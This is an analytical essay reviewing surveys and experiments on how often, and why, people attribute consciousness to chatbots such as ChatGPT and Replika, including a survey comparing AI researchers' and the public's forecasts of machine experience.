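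They may well have misunderstood it. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce could reasonably count it as a social AI application. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a narrower question, and one in ten US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support. Fewer said they use them for companionship.

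If many participants answered this way, the companion-app question partly measured how people use ordinary chatbots. It would then be misleading to conclude that using ChatGPT doesn't affect how much consciousness people see in it. The kind of use might make a large difference even if the amount makes little. People who treat a chatbot as company might see more consciousness in it than people who use it to write emails, even if both use it daily.

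### People who choose high answers throughout

False answers could produce the same pattern, because people who always choose the top option would say both that they use companion apps constantly and that ChatGPT is clearly conscious. Such answers distort the companion-app result more than the other two. At least half of the sample reported using a digital assistant every day, so a false claim of heavy use is close to the average. Because most people have never used a companion app, anyone who falsely claims to use one constantly is an outlier who strongly affects the correlation. A habit of choosing high answers would therefore make the least used kind of AI look like the best predictor of consciousness ratings, as companion apps did in the follow-up.

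By the same reconstruction as before, companion-app use on its own correlates with the consciousness rating at about .39. If just ten of the 403 people chose the top answer to both questions, that would produce a correlation of about .17, even if use and ratings were unrelated among everyone else.

But there can't have been many more than ten people who always chose the top rating. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten feelings, and the average was 12 with a standard deviation of 19. If 18 people had given 100 to every feeling, they alone would account for nearly all the variation in these ratings, and other participants must have varied too. People who always choose the top rating could therefore explain a good part of the companion-app result, but probably not all of it. People who give 70 or 80 to everything would add to the effect.

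The check questions appeared at random during the quiz and asked which answer ChatGPT had given in the previous round. They caught people who weren't paying attention, but would not catch attentive people who tended to exaggerate.

If the companion-app relation is at least partly real, it could run in either direction. An app that expresses affection and remembers a user's bad day may lead that user to see chatbots as conscious, and the belief may then carry over to ChatGPT. Or people who readily see minds in things may find companion apps more appealing. Loneliness could also lead people both to use these apps and to look for minds in chatbots. Colombatto and colleagues mention that beliefs about one system may generalize to another, and that they may depend on the user's personality or circumstances.

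### What the open data could settle

The data from both surveys are public, and a few simple analyses would answer much of this. The most obvious is to correlate chatbot use with the consciousness ratings in the 2024 sample, without the other predictors. If the result is close to .2, the follow-up replicates the first survey's finding, and the apparent conflict comes from adding those predictors.

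Another analysis would include only the people who had never used a companion app, at least half of the sample. This would exclude most of those who choose high answers throughout and anyone who counted ChatGPT as a companion. If chatbot use were still associated with higher ratings, that would be good evidence for a link with ordinary use. If it weren't, the first claim would hold only for people who use AI for company.

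The ratings of the 20 mental states could help distinguish exaggeration from belief. Someone who chooses high answers out of habit should give high ratings to everything from memory to resentment. Someone attached to a companion app should give unusually high ratings mainly to feelings such as happiness and hope. A reanalysis could also count how many participants claimed heavy use of all three kinds of AI, and check whether the companion-app result holds without them.

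Using a single coefficient for the scale of use means assuming that each step makes the same difference, so that going from never having used a companion app to having tried one a couple of times counts as much as going from weekly to daily use. The relation might come entirely from a few daily users, or from the difference between people who have tried such an app and people who haven't. Splitting the sample by answer would show which, although some groups would be small.

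Every participant answered only once, so no reanalysis can show whether people used ChatGPT before they came to believe it was conscious. Reanalysis also can't show how many people meant what they said. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) criticizes surveys including Colombatto and Fleming's for treating people's answers as their beliefs, since a person can say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it. The paper also distinguishes direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from indirect ones, such as "it cares", which only imply consciousness.

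This objection may apply especially to users of companion apps, who may talk in the indirect way every day. Someone used to saying that a Replika character cares might give ChatGPT a high rating out of the same habit. The question about ChatGPT was direct, but a rating doesn't show how seriously someone means it. How people use ChatGPT's advice might reveal more, and the 2024 study tested that.

### Following advice from ChatGPT

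The test was a quiz with 40 rounds. In each round, participants saw two countries and chose the one with the larger or smaller population. They then saw ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. For example, if a participant had picked Colombia as larger than Germany, the screen would show that ChatGPT had picked Germany and ask whether the participant wanted to switch.

The researchers took all the advice from the answers of ten people who had done the quiz earlier, not from ChatGPT. This let them control its accuracy and format. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%), so following it would not help on average. The final answers were hardly better, at 63.1%.

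The advice contradicted the participant's first answer in 39% of rounds, and participants then switched 58% of the time. They did not become more sceptical as the quiz went on. Those who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it noticeably more often, perhaps because they never learned the correct populations.

Colombatto and colleagues then compared how often people switched with how they had rated ChatGPT's mind. Consciousness ratings were only weakly related to switching, with a correlation of −.10. The Bayes factors were inconclusive about whether this correlation differs from zero, but they gave strong evidence against a positive one, since the data are about fifty times as likely if there is no correlation as if there is a positive one. Among people who gave ChatGPT a consciousness rating above 1, the correlation was −.14.

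The separate ratings of intelligence and experience were more informative because they were related to switching in opposite ways. Among people who saw almost no feeling in ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. Among people who gave it an average rating for intelligence, those who rated its experience 10 points higher switched perhaps 4 or 5 percentage points less often, though rounding in the published coefficients makes this imprecise. Consciousness ratings rise with both intelligence and experience ratings, so the opposite effects may largely cancel out.

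Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs that a machine will be accurate, and may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. The quiz tested factual knowledge, and they expect that the capacity for emotion could matter more for advice on relationships or mental health. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has feelings may therefore ignore its answer to a factual question but still ask it for personal advice.

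Each step up in companion-app use went with switching to ChatGPT's answer 2.3 points less often, and each step up in digital-assistant use went with switching 3 points more often. Chatbot use made no clear difference. The people who reported using companion apps most were therefore the most likely to call ChatGPT conscious and among the least likely to take its advice on geography. This is weak evidence against the idea that they simply agree with everything, since they should then have accepted the advice too.

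The quiz results are a reason not to treat mind attribution as one thing when studying fear of AI. People who thought that a chatbot could reason and plan relied on it more in this quiz, though they might have been expected to be wary of it. But wrong answers had no consequences for them, and somebody could happily take geography advice from a system while worrying about what its successors will do.

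### A larger survey in Poland

Other researchers have since asked related questions, though most of these surveys don't allow a direct comparison. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), the Korean study that Kang and Kim draw on, used 99 passages from conversations with the chatbot Claude 3 Opus. Participants rated how conscious each passage seemed, and a person could find a passage moving while believing that no chatbot is conscious.

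A Polish survey comes much closer to a repeat. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a preprint written after Colombatto and Fleming's paper appeared, reports that 74% of 1,736 members of a nationwide online panel rated ChatGPT above 1 on the same scale of 1 to 100. The sample is more than four times as large as either American one, and its margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

The preprint describes this result as close to the American findings. It is close to the 67% from 2023, but 17 points higher than the 57% from 2024. Poles may be more open to the idea than Americans, or the kind of sample may matter more than the country. The 57% comes from a Prolific sample, and Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific participants gave AI lower mind ratings than a national sample did. If the same holds for questions about ChatGPT, the American public may be closer to the Polish figure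 than the follow-up suggests.

Differences between groups of Poles were small. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, and people on the political right attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT. The American data from late 2024 show the same pattern for age and politics. Pauketat and colleagues analysed the five-point gap in mind ratings between their two samples. The national sample's more conservative politics accounted for about 5% of the gap, or about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and its slightly higher age narrowed the gap by about the same amount.

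The main findings of the Polish survey concern age, education and politics rather than frequency of use, so they bear on the first claim only indirectly. If younger people both use chatbots more and are slightly more willing to call them conscious, age could explain part of a correlation of .2, and any real effect of use would be even smaller. But the age differences are so small that age could explain only a little of the correlation.

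The preprint uses the psychologist Nicholas Epley's theory of anthropomorphism to explain why so many people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT. On this theory, people see a mind in it because they know little about how it works, because it behaves so much like a human and because some of them lack company. The theory fits the finding that educated people are slightly more sceptical, if they know more about the technology. It would also fit the American result on companion apps, since people who lack company have the most reason to use them. More time with ChatGPT could then have opposite effects on different people, making one user more familiar with how it works and giving another the company they were missing.

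## Experiments on whether using a chatbot makes people see a mind in it

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious, but they had chosen how much to use it, so their use may not have caused the higher ratings. An experiment can test whether use has this effect by assigning it at random.

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 400 people and gives a chatbot to those who get heads. The two groups will have roughly equal numbers of lonely people, young people and people who readily see minds in things, and will also be roughly balanced on traits nobody thought to measure. If the chatbot group later attributes more mind to chatbots, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance, then being given the chatbot caused it.

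Small experiments can miss a modest effect, however. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, two groups of 200 will often differ by 2 or 3 points, and occasionally by 5, even if the chatbot has no effect. Besides large groups, an experiment needs both groups to rate the same system and most participants to stay until the end. No experiment so far has met all these conditions over months of ordinary use, but several have met some of them.

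### Ratings before and after a few replies

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, studied how exposure to a chatbot changes the mind people see in it. In a March 2023 preprint, four months after ChatGPT came out, they had reported that people attributed more of a mind to ChatGPT after briefly seeing its replies than before. The size of the increase depended on how readily people anthropomorphize things in general.

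The 2026 paper reports four experiments with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others chatted with one themselves. One of the researchers writes in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026) that even a brief demonstration raised ratings of agency, but raised ratings of experience only in some cases.

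Reading selected examples sometimes raised the ratings more than a live conversation did. The researchers think this is because many of the people who chatted asked factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the readers saw the chatbot joke, invent and reason in unusual ways. If that is right, someone could use ChatGPT every day to look things up and rarely see the kind of reply that makes it seem to have a mind.

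People who had used chatbots more before the experiments gave higher ratings overall, and so did people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize. Both results are correlations, like those in the surveys, because the researchers did not assign either characteristic.

### Whether asking twice produces the increase

People who rate how much of a mind ChatGPT has, read some impressive replies and then answer the same questions again can easily guess that the researchers expect their ratings to change. Some will change them for that reason. Others may change them because they have had longer to think about the question. Either way, ratings could rise without the replies having persuaded anyone.

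The difference between reading and chatting is some evidence against this explanation. If the second round of questions caused the whole increase, ratings should have gone up about equally whatever participants did in between. But replies chosen to impress also make the study's purpose easier to guess, so the difference isn't conclusive.

The same team also used before-and-after ratings in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), but this time people rated their own agency and experience, and how far these capacities are unique to humans. According to pilyoung's summary of the paper, 133 people took part online and read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions between the two sets of ratings. Afterwards they rated their own minds higher and rated human minds as less unique.

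It is a little worrying that participants' ratings of their own ability to feel rose too, because ChatGPT's answers contain no information about that. Comparing themselves with a machine may have made people think better of themselves, or people may rate any mind higher the second time they are asked. The fall in uniqueness shows that not all the ratings rose, but participants who had guessed the experiment's purpose might also have reported such a fall.

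Experiments that ask each person only once avoid the problem. In Colombatto and colleagues' follow-up survey, taking the population quiz before rating ChatGPT raised people's ratings of its consciousness slightly, if at all.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, run in August 2025 with 604 US adults who had little technical knowledge of AI. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned participants to rate the mental capacities of language models either before or after the questions. Overall, the two groups gave about the same ratings for both thinking and emotion.

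In two of the study's four groups, people who had already worked with Theta gave language models lower ratings for thinking, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. These differences are only just significant (p = .042 and p = .015) and come from eight such comparisons, so they may be due to chance. Theta was also a poor example of machine intelligence, because it was designed so that half of its answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves.

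The two experiments that asked people only once therefore found a smaller effect than those that asked twice, or no effect. But both used factual questions, and Jacobs and colleagues suspect that factual exchanges do the least to make a chatbot seem to have a mind. The before-and-after increases could come partly from repeating the questions and partly from livelier replies. To separate the two, researchers could have people rate a chatbot once, after either factual or expressive replies.

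### Which replies seem conscious

The Korean study of 99 passages written by Claude 3 Opus supports the idea that the content of a reply matters. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including fluency, empathy, knowledge and the AI's reflection on its own inner states. They then ran a separate regression for each of the 123 participants to see which features went with that person's consciousness ratings. The features predicted the ratings of 82 participants better than chance.

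Self-reflection made a clear difference to the ratings of 39 of those 82 people, and expressions of emotion did for 35. Both mostly raised the ratings. A heavy emphasis on knowledge also made a clear difference for 39 people, but mostly lowered their ratings. This fits the results on factual questions, because a chatbot that gives the population of Colombia is displaying knowledge, the feature that most often made a passage seem less conscious.

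People also fell into seven groups with different rating patterns. For instance, fluent writing lowered the ratings in one group and raised them in another. An average effect of chatbot use could therefore hide opposite reactions to the same conversation.

The passages came from real dialogues, so the features were not independently assigned. Emotional passages may also have differed from the rest in topic or length. A stricter experiment would use versions of one passage that differ in a single feature.

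At the end, participants rated the overall likelihood that Claude 3 Opus has subjective consciousness. Those who used chatbots more often tended to give higher ratings (ρ = .31, a rank correlation, read much like r). So did those who knew more about how language models work (ρ = .34), which counts against the idea that such knowledge makes people less likely to see a mind in a chatbot. These are again survey correlations, and participants gave their ratings just after reading 99 passages, many about the chatbot's inner life.

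### What people are told about chatbots

People who use a chatbot also see how its maker describes it. Replika's maker, for example, advertises the companion app as "always on your side". Users could see a mind in Replika because of their conversations with it or because of such descriptions. An experiment on the descriptions alone can show whether they could plausibly have this effect.

Chen, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2024, which they first described in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. They randomly assigned 470 US adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video explained that language models produce text by predicting the next word, and another gave tips for using them. The third presented the models as companions and compared a conversation with one to talking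 to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The table gives the average ratings, with the items in three groups that earlier research on mind perception proposed.

| Video | All 40 items | Bodily feelings, desires and will | Emotions and morality | Perception and thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
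| Companion | 3.37 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |
| Tool | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
| Machine | 2.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
| None | 2.89 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |

The companion video raised the overall average by about half a point. Judging by the published standard errors, that is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect for a short video. It means about three in four people who watched it would score above the average person who watched nothing. Viewers may partly have repeated what they had just heard, since the video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, such as having a personality. But ratings of the other 35, which included having intentions and telling right from wrong, also rose, from 2.66 to 3.05.

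The video about next-word prediction had no reliable effect on the ratings, even though it explained why a chatbot can sound human without necessarily thinking like a person. Together with the Korean result on knowledge, this makes it doubtful that people see minds in chatbots mainly because they don't know how chatbots work. But a few minutes of explanation may be too little to change anyone's view.

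The companion effect appeared again in the August 2025 study, with new participants. Ratings of thinking on the items common to both studies were 5.22, compared with 5.58 nine months earlier, while ratings of emotion hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. They had also changed the screening criterion from self-reported knowledge of AI to self-reported use of language models, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

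Subtler messages may have no effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people rate language models and varied whether a news story described the models in human terms or as computation. The wording made no difference to the ratings. The companion video was much more explicit, telling viewers that language models are social agents. Neither experiment tested how long an effect lasts, so it is unclear whether an advertisement seen once would still affect people's views after weeks of using an app.

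### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied something closer to ordinary use in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants provided time-stamped screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis included only the 155 people who finished, 78 of them in the chatbot group.

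On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated their task on 22 items about human likeness and mental capacities, such as feeling pain, planning actions and being conscious of the user. These ratings do not directly test whether using a chatbot makes people see more of a mind in it, because the chatbot group rated Replika and the other group rated the word games. Even a large difference between the groups would show only that Replika seems to have more of a mind than word games do. Participants gave no rating on day 1 because they had not yet begun their task, so there is no baseline for the first week, when opinions may have changed most. The researchers compared the groups over time on five other measures, including loneliness and social health, but not on these ratings.

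The study is much more informative about the opposite direction, how people's state of mind beforehand affects what they see in a chatbot. Before learning which task they would get, participants said how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. In the chatbot group, those who wanted this more tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika afterwards (ρ = .40). The same question hardly predicted how people rated the word games (ρ = .07), so the correlation is unlikely to come from some people giving high answers to every question.

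Loneliness did not predict attribution (ρ = .03). But *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis by Jacobs, found that lonelier people attribute more experience, though not more agency, to language models, and that the link depends on how much they have used such systems before. Guingrich and Graziano suspect that the wish to connect matters more than the lack of company, since people who have been lonely for a long time may stop seeking contact.

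They also looked at which of 29 traits and attitudes from day 1 best predicted attribution over the three weeks. One method, LASSO regression, drops weak predictors and tests the rest on people left out of the calculation. It kept six: the desire to connect and five measures of how people already saw AI, including whether they thought it had agency and consciousness. Together these explained about 35% of the differences in attribution, equivalent to a correlation of nearly .6. The estimate comes from only 78 people, but it is far above the correlation of about .2 between chatbot use and consciousness ratings in the American surveys. People's views of AI before they opened the app seem to have mattered a good deal.

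People who saw more of a mind in Replika also reported that it had a larger effect on their social life and close relationships (ρ = .52), usually a helpful one. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, which in turn makes the chatbot affect their relationships. In their analysis, seeing a mind in the chatbot accounted for a little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect.

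The experiment randomized who used Replika but not who saw a mind in it, so the chain rests on correlations within the chatbot group. People who enjoyed the app could have rated it generously on everything. People who saw more of a mind in the word games also reported a larger effect from them (ρ = .33), which is hard to explain without a rating habit like this.

In a follow-up four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group who responded had kept using Replika at all, compared with 62% who had kept playing word games. Six of the 65 were still using it. People who choose to use companion apps for months are therefore probably quite unlike the average person who tries one. A survey that finds they attribute more mind to chatbots is comparing the few who kept using the apps with everyone else.

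### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The best evidence that longer exposure changes beliefs comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In this experiment, the trait was how much the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, and researchers randomly assigned its strength for each participant. All participants talked to a chatbot, so the experiment tests the effect of how a chatbot behaves, not the effect of using one.

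After a month, exposure to relationship-seeking AI had raised people's impression that AI seems conscious by 11.0 percentage points. Their belief that AI really is conscious rose less, by 4.9 points, on a separate score that combined five answers about whether AI is conscious, feels emotions, is self-aware, experiences pleasure and experiences pain. Most participants still did not believe that AI is truly conscious.

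A single exposure raised the belief score by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Repeated exposure raised it by about 4 points more. The two effects probably do differ, although one being significant and the other not doesn't prove it. If the single and repeated exposures involved different people, the published p-values imply that the difference is at least twice its standard error. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations to generalize from one AI to AI systems as a whole.

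Participants answered the belief questions only at the end, so the problem of asking twice does not affect this result. They could still have noticed that their chatbot was unusually affectionate and guessed what the study was about, but that is a less likely explanation after a month of conversations than after a five-minute demonstration.

A smaller trial used a standard chatbot instructed to be friendly. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 people from a university in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day over five days and kept a journal for another five, in random order. They rated AI as more empathetic and more lifelike after using ChatGPT than after journaling, but not as significantly more human. The researchers think users may regard a chatbot as a living thing of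 its own kind.

With 52 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Its design also makes a lasting effect harder to detect, because about half of the participants talked to ChatGPT first. Any increase in their ratings that outlasted the weekend between the two weeks would also have raised their ratings after journaling, shrinking the difference between the two conditions.

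### How much of the survey link use could explain

The month-long trial gives a rough idea of how much of the link found in the survey could come from using chatbots. In the 2024 survey, the heaviest users of companion apps gave consciousness ratings about 31 points higher than people who had never used one. A month with relationship-seeking AI raised belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points, a sixth of that gap. It raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by more, equal to about a third of the gap. The two studies used different questions and comparisons, so these fractions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that much of the gap could come from attitudes and needs that people had before they downloaded an app, and from careless answers.

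Longer use might close more of the gap if its effect builds month by month, or it might add little once the novelty is gone. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and felt less drawn to it over time. That study measured liking rather than mind attribution, and Mitsuku was far less capable in conversation than current chatbots.

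The experiments suggest that brief conversations with a chatbot make people see slightly more mind in it when its replies are expressive or creative, and have little or no effect when they are factual. People who already anthropomorphize or want company are likely to see more mind in a chatbot than others do after the same conversations. The experiments also suggest a modest effect after a month with an AI that seeks a relationship with the user. No experiment has yet tested whether using a chatbot for months for ordinary tasks, such as emails, code and homework, makes people see a mind in it.

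## The 2024 survey of AI researchers and the US public

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and US adults how likely AI is to have subjective experience, now or later, and whether this would make it more dangerous to humanity (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The two groups gave similar answers about experience, which suggests that not knowing how AI works isn't the only reason people see minds in it. They differed more about danger.

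### Samples and definition

The team recruited the public through Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Of the 838 people who started, 12 failed an attention check that told them to pick 2021 as the current year and one left before reaching it, leaving 825. As with other Prolific samples, these respondents may see less mind in AI than Americans as a whole do.

To find AI researchers, the team listed people who had published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in one journal, and emailed 10,550 of them, chosen at random. The email reached 9,407 people, and 582 of them (6.2%) answered at least the first question. The team offered the equivalent of $50 and told them only that the survey was about AI, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to sign up. Some may have quit when they saw the topic, but 86% of those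 who started finished. The 94% who received the email but didn't respond could still hold different views.

Most of these AI researchers were young academics, and only about one in six worked in industry. They were experts on machine learning, but few can have worked on the best-known chatbots. About a third used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) more than once a day, compared with 7% of the public.

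The survey defined subjective experience as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of ...", and gave perceiving, pleasure and pain as examples. This definition describes phenomenal consciousness, though the examples of pleasure and pain may have led some people to think of sentience.

Both groups may have understood the idea poorly. Before seeing the full definition, a random third of each group answered a question about which capacities consciousness requires. Only 51% of the public and 53% of the AI researchers chose subjective experience, which many philosophers regard as what makes a being conscious.

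### Forecasts of subjective experience in AI

A random half of each group estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists in 2024, 2034 and 2100. Everyone estimated the probability that no such system will ever exist. The middle half in the table leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of answers.

| Probability that such AI exists | Public: median | Public: mean | Public: middle half | AI researchers: median | AI researchers: mean | AI researchers: middle half |
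|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 16% | 0–25% | 1% | 12% | 0–10% |
| In 2034 | 30% | 36% | 7–60% | 25% | 34% | 5–60% |
| In 2100 | 60% | 58% | 24–95% | 70% | 61% | 30–95% |
| Never | 25% | 37% | 3–70% | 10% | 29% | 1–50% |

After Dreksler and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three dates. The public's mean for 2024 was 4 points higher, which would have been narrowly significant without the correction (p = .041). The public was therefore perhaps slightly more willing to see experience in current AI. The groups did differ on "never", with the public clearly more willing to rule out experience in AI for good.

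An earlier question asked for the first year in which some AI system is more likely than not to have subjective experience. The choices were 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, and never, and this format may give different results from a question about percentages. Among the public, 18% chose 2024, as did 17% of the AI researchers. Careless clicking on the first option can't explain most of these answers, because the survey asked the same question about seven other capacities, and only 5% of the public and 6% of the AI researchers chose 2024 for emotions. Anyone who chose 2024 every time would be in that smaller group.

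The forecasts were lower when the question emphasized pain. Later in the survey, 254 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI able to suffer already existed. Their median estimate was 0% and their mean was 5%, compared with 1% and 12% for AI with subjective experience. For 2100, their mean estimate was 41%, compared with 61% for subjective experience.

### Why the means and medians differ

The AI researchers' mean answer for 2024 was 12%, which is twelve times their median and higher than three quarters of their answers. The lowest quarter all answered 0%, the next quarter at most 1%, and the next at most 10%, so these three quarters add at most (0 + 1 + 10) ÷ 4 = 2.75 points to the mean. The highest quarter must therefore have averaged at least 37%.

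The same calculation for the public gives at least 35% for the highest quarter. Most people in both groups thought it very unlikely that any AI had experience in 2024, but a sizeable minority thought it a serious possibility. This minority barely affects the median but greatly raises the mean, which is why the AI researchers' median estimate was 1% and their mean was 12%.

Some of the high answers may reflect ignorance more than belief, since a person with no idea may well answer 50%. Both groups rated their confidence in their estimates at just over 50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

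For 2100, the AI researchers' mean is below their median of 70%, because a quarter of them answered at least 40 points below the median and nobody could answer more than 30 points above it.

Medians also don't have to add up as probabilities do. If each respondent's probabilities add up to 100%, the means must too, but the medians need not. Among members of the public who answered both questions, the mean probability was about 58% that AI would have experience by 2100 and 37% that it never would, which leaves about 5% for AI that first has experience after 2100. The public's medians, 60% and 25%, would leave 15%.

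### Whether experience would make AI more dangerous

The statement closest to catastrophic concern was that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of AI researchers. Each person saw a random seven of 14 statements about risk and governance, so these percentages come from 383 members of the public and 263 AI researchers, with margins of error of about 5 and 6 points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

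The statement is that if an AI had subjective experience, it would be more dangerous than one that didn't. People can agree with this without believing that any such AI exists. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT feels nothing may even find the thought reassuring.

The statement is also a comparison, so it doesn't measure how afraid anyone is. A person who expects AI to wipe out humanity whether or not it feels anything could disagree, because experience would make no difference. Someone who thinks AI is very safe could still agree that experience would make it slightly less safe.

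People who accept the conditional and also see experience in today's chatbots have a reason to find those chatbots more dangerous. But as with the AIMS figures, the number of people who hold both views can't be determined from separate percentages. It could be anywhere from none to all of the 18% of the public who chose 2024. A figure near zero is plausible, since people who think AI already has experience may have concluded from its record so far that experience does little harm.

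Dreksler and colleagues collected both answers from the same people, so their data could show how strongly the two views are correlated. The predictors in their published regressions are AI use and personal traits, not beliefs about experience. About 355 members of the public gave an opinion on the danger statement, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .15 between that opinion and the year they chose. The team plans to release the data once a journal publishes the paper. The correlation would still concern a hypothetical comparison rather than fear of existing chatbots.

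Respondents also associated experience with better behaviour, though less often. Among the public, 38% agreed that AI with subjective experience could behave more morally towards humanity than AI without it, as did 31% of the AI researchers. The public was more likely to agree than disagree, while the AI researchers were slightly more likely to disagree.

In the survey, 85% of the public and 68% of the AI researchers said developers should introduce safeguards now against the risks of AI with subjective experience. These answers can't be counted as fear of AI, because Dreksler and colleagues could not tell whether people wanted to protect humans or the AI systems themselves.

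### Frequency of AI use

Participants reported how often they used generative AI on a seven-step scale, from never to more than once a day. The team ran regressions to test whether frequency of use predicted people's answers, controlling for age, gender, religiosity and political orientation. These analyses were exploratory, and the team did not correct for the number of tests.

The forecast regressions predicted the year in which each person thought the probability of AI with subjective experience would reach 50%. In the public sample, use did not predict this year, but a few people gave dates centuries away, which weakens the test. Among those who named a year directly, the median was 2050, the mean was 2179 and the standard deviation was 463 years. With so much variation, each step up in use would have had to shift the forecast by roughly 20 years to reach the usual threshold for statistical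 significance. The result therefore does not rule out a considerable relation between use and expectations.

Among the AI researchers, more frequent users tended to give earlier forecasts, and none of the other four traits predicted the forecasts. Because of the outliers, Dreksler and colleagues warn against taking the size of the coefficient at face value and point to the medians instead.

| AI researchers' use of generative AI | Median year for a 50% chance | Number of people |
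|---|---|---|
| Tried once or twice, then stopped | 2088 | 27 |
| Once every few months | 2055 | 19 |
| About once a month | 2050 | 44 |
| About once a week | 2050 | 93 |
| About once a day | 2048 | 92 |
| More than once a day | 2043 | 151 |

The two AI researchers who had never used generative AI both answered 2075. Most of the decline in the table comes from fewer than 50 people who rarely used generative AI or had stopped using it. The answers of monthly users and the heaviest users differ by only seven years. Using these systems may have persuaded some AI researchers that machine experience is near, but those who expect fast progress in AI probably also use it more.

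Neither result directly tests the claim that heavier users see more mind in chatbots, because the regressions predicted respondents' estimates of when AI might come to have experience, not their views of the chatbots people use now. A regression on the probabilities for 2024 would be a more direct test.

Members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that experience would make AI more dangerous. They were also more likely to think it could make AI behave more morally, to want governments and developers to pursue AI systems with experience, and to oppose banning or discouraging them. How much people used generative AI predicted their answers to six of the 14 statements, while chance alone would produce about one such link. The pattern is probably real, but it looks more like a general liking for AI than a particular view about experience and danger.

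Among the US public, the heaviest users of AI were the least worried on this statement. One might expect the opposite if using AI led people to see minds in it and seeing minds made them afraid. Among the AI researchers, use did not significantly predict agreement, but a relation was harder to detect because they were a smaller group and most of them used generative AI at least weekly.

### Whether attribution is only a layperson's error

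Seeing experience in AI is an error only if AI has none, and nobody can currently establish that, as Comșa argues. In their review of earlier work, Dreksler and colleagues report that most academic experts think current AI systems are not conscious. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT is conscious disagrees with these experts, but the median member of the public, who puts the chance at 5%, does not.

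The survey is fairly strong evidence that a poor understanding of the technology doesn't fully explain why people attribute experience to AI. The median AI researcher was more dismissive of experience in current AI than the median member of the public, but nearly the same share of each group thought that some AI probably already had subjective experience. This is consistent with the Korean study's result on knowledge of language models.

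The AI researchers were more likely than the public to attribute several other capacities to current AI. Among the researchers, 41% thought that some AI was already more likely than not to perceive and be aware of the world, compared with 25% of the public. The figures were 26% and 14% for having and acting on desires, an aspect of agency, and 11% and 6% for having positive and negative experiences such as pleasure and pain. Intelligence was the only capacity that the public was clearly more likely to attribute to AI, at 59% to 40%.

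Each group also overestimated how likely the other thought AI was to have experience. The AI researchers' median guess was that a typical member of the public would put the chance for 2034 at 50%, but the public's actual median was 30%. The public's median guess for AI experts was also 50%, but the researchers' actual median was 25%.

People can know how to train a neural network without knowing whether it feels anything, so the AI researchers could be making the same mistake as everyone else. People who study minds are arguably better judges. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted two years before ChatGPT, in which 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI was conscious and 3% accepted or leaned towards it. The philosophers were much more open to future AI being conscious, with 39% for and 27% against.

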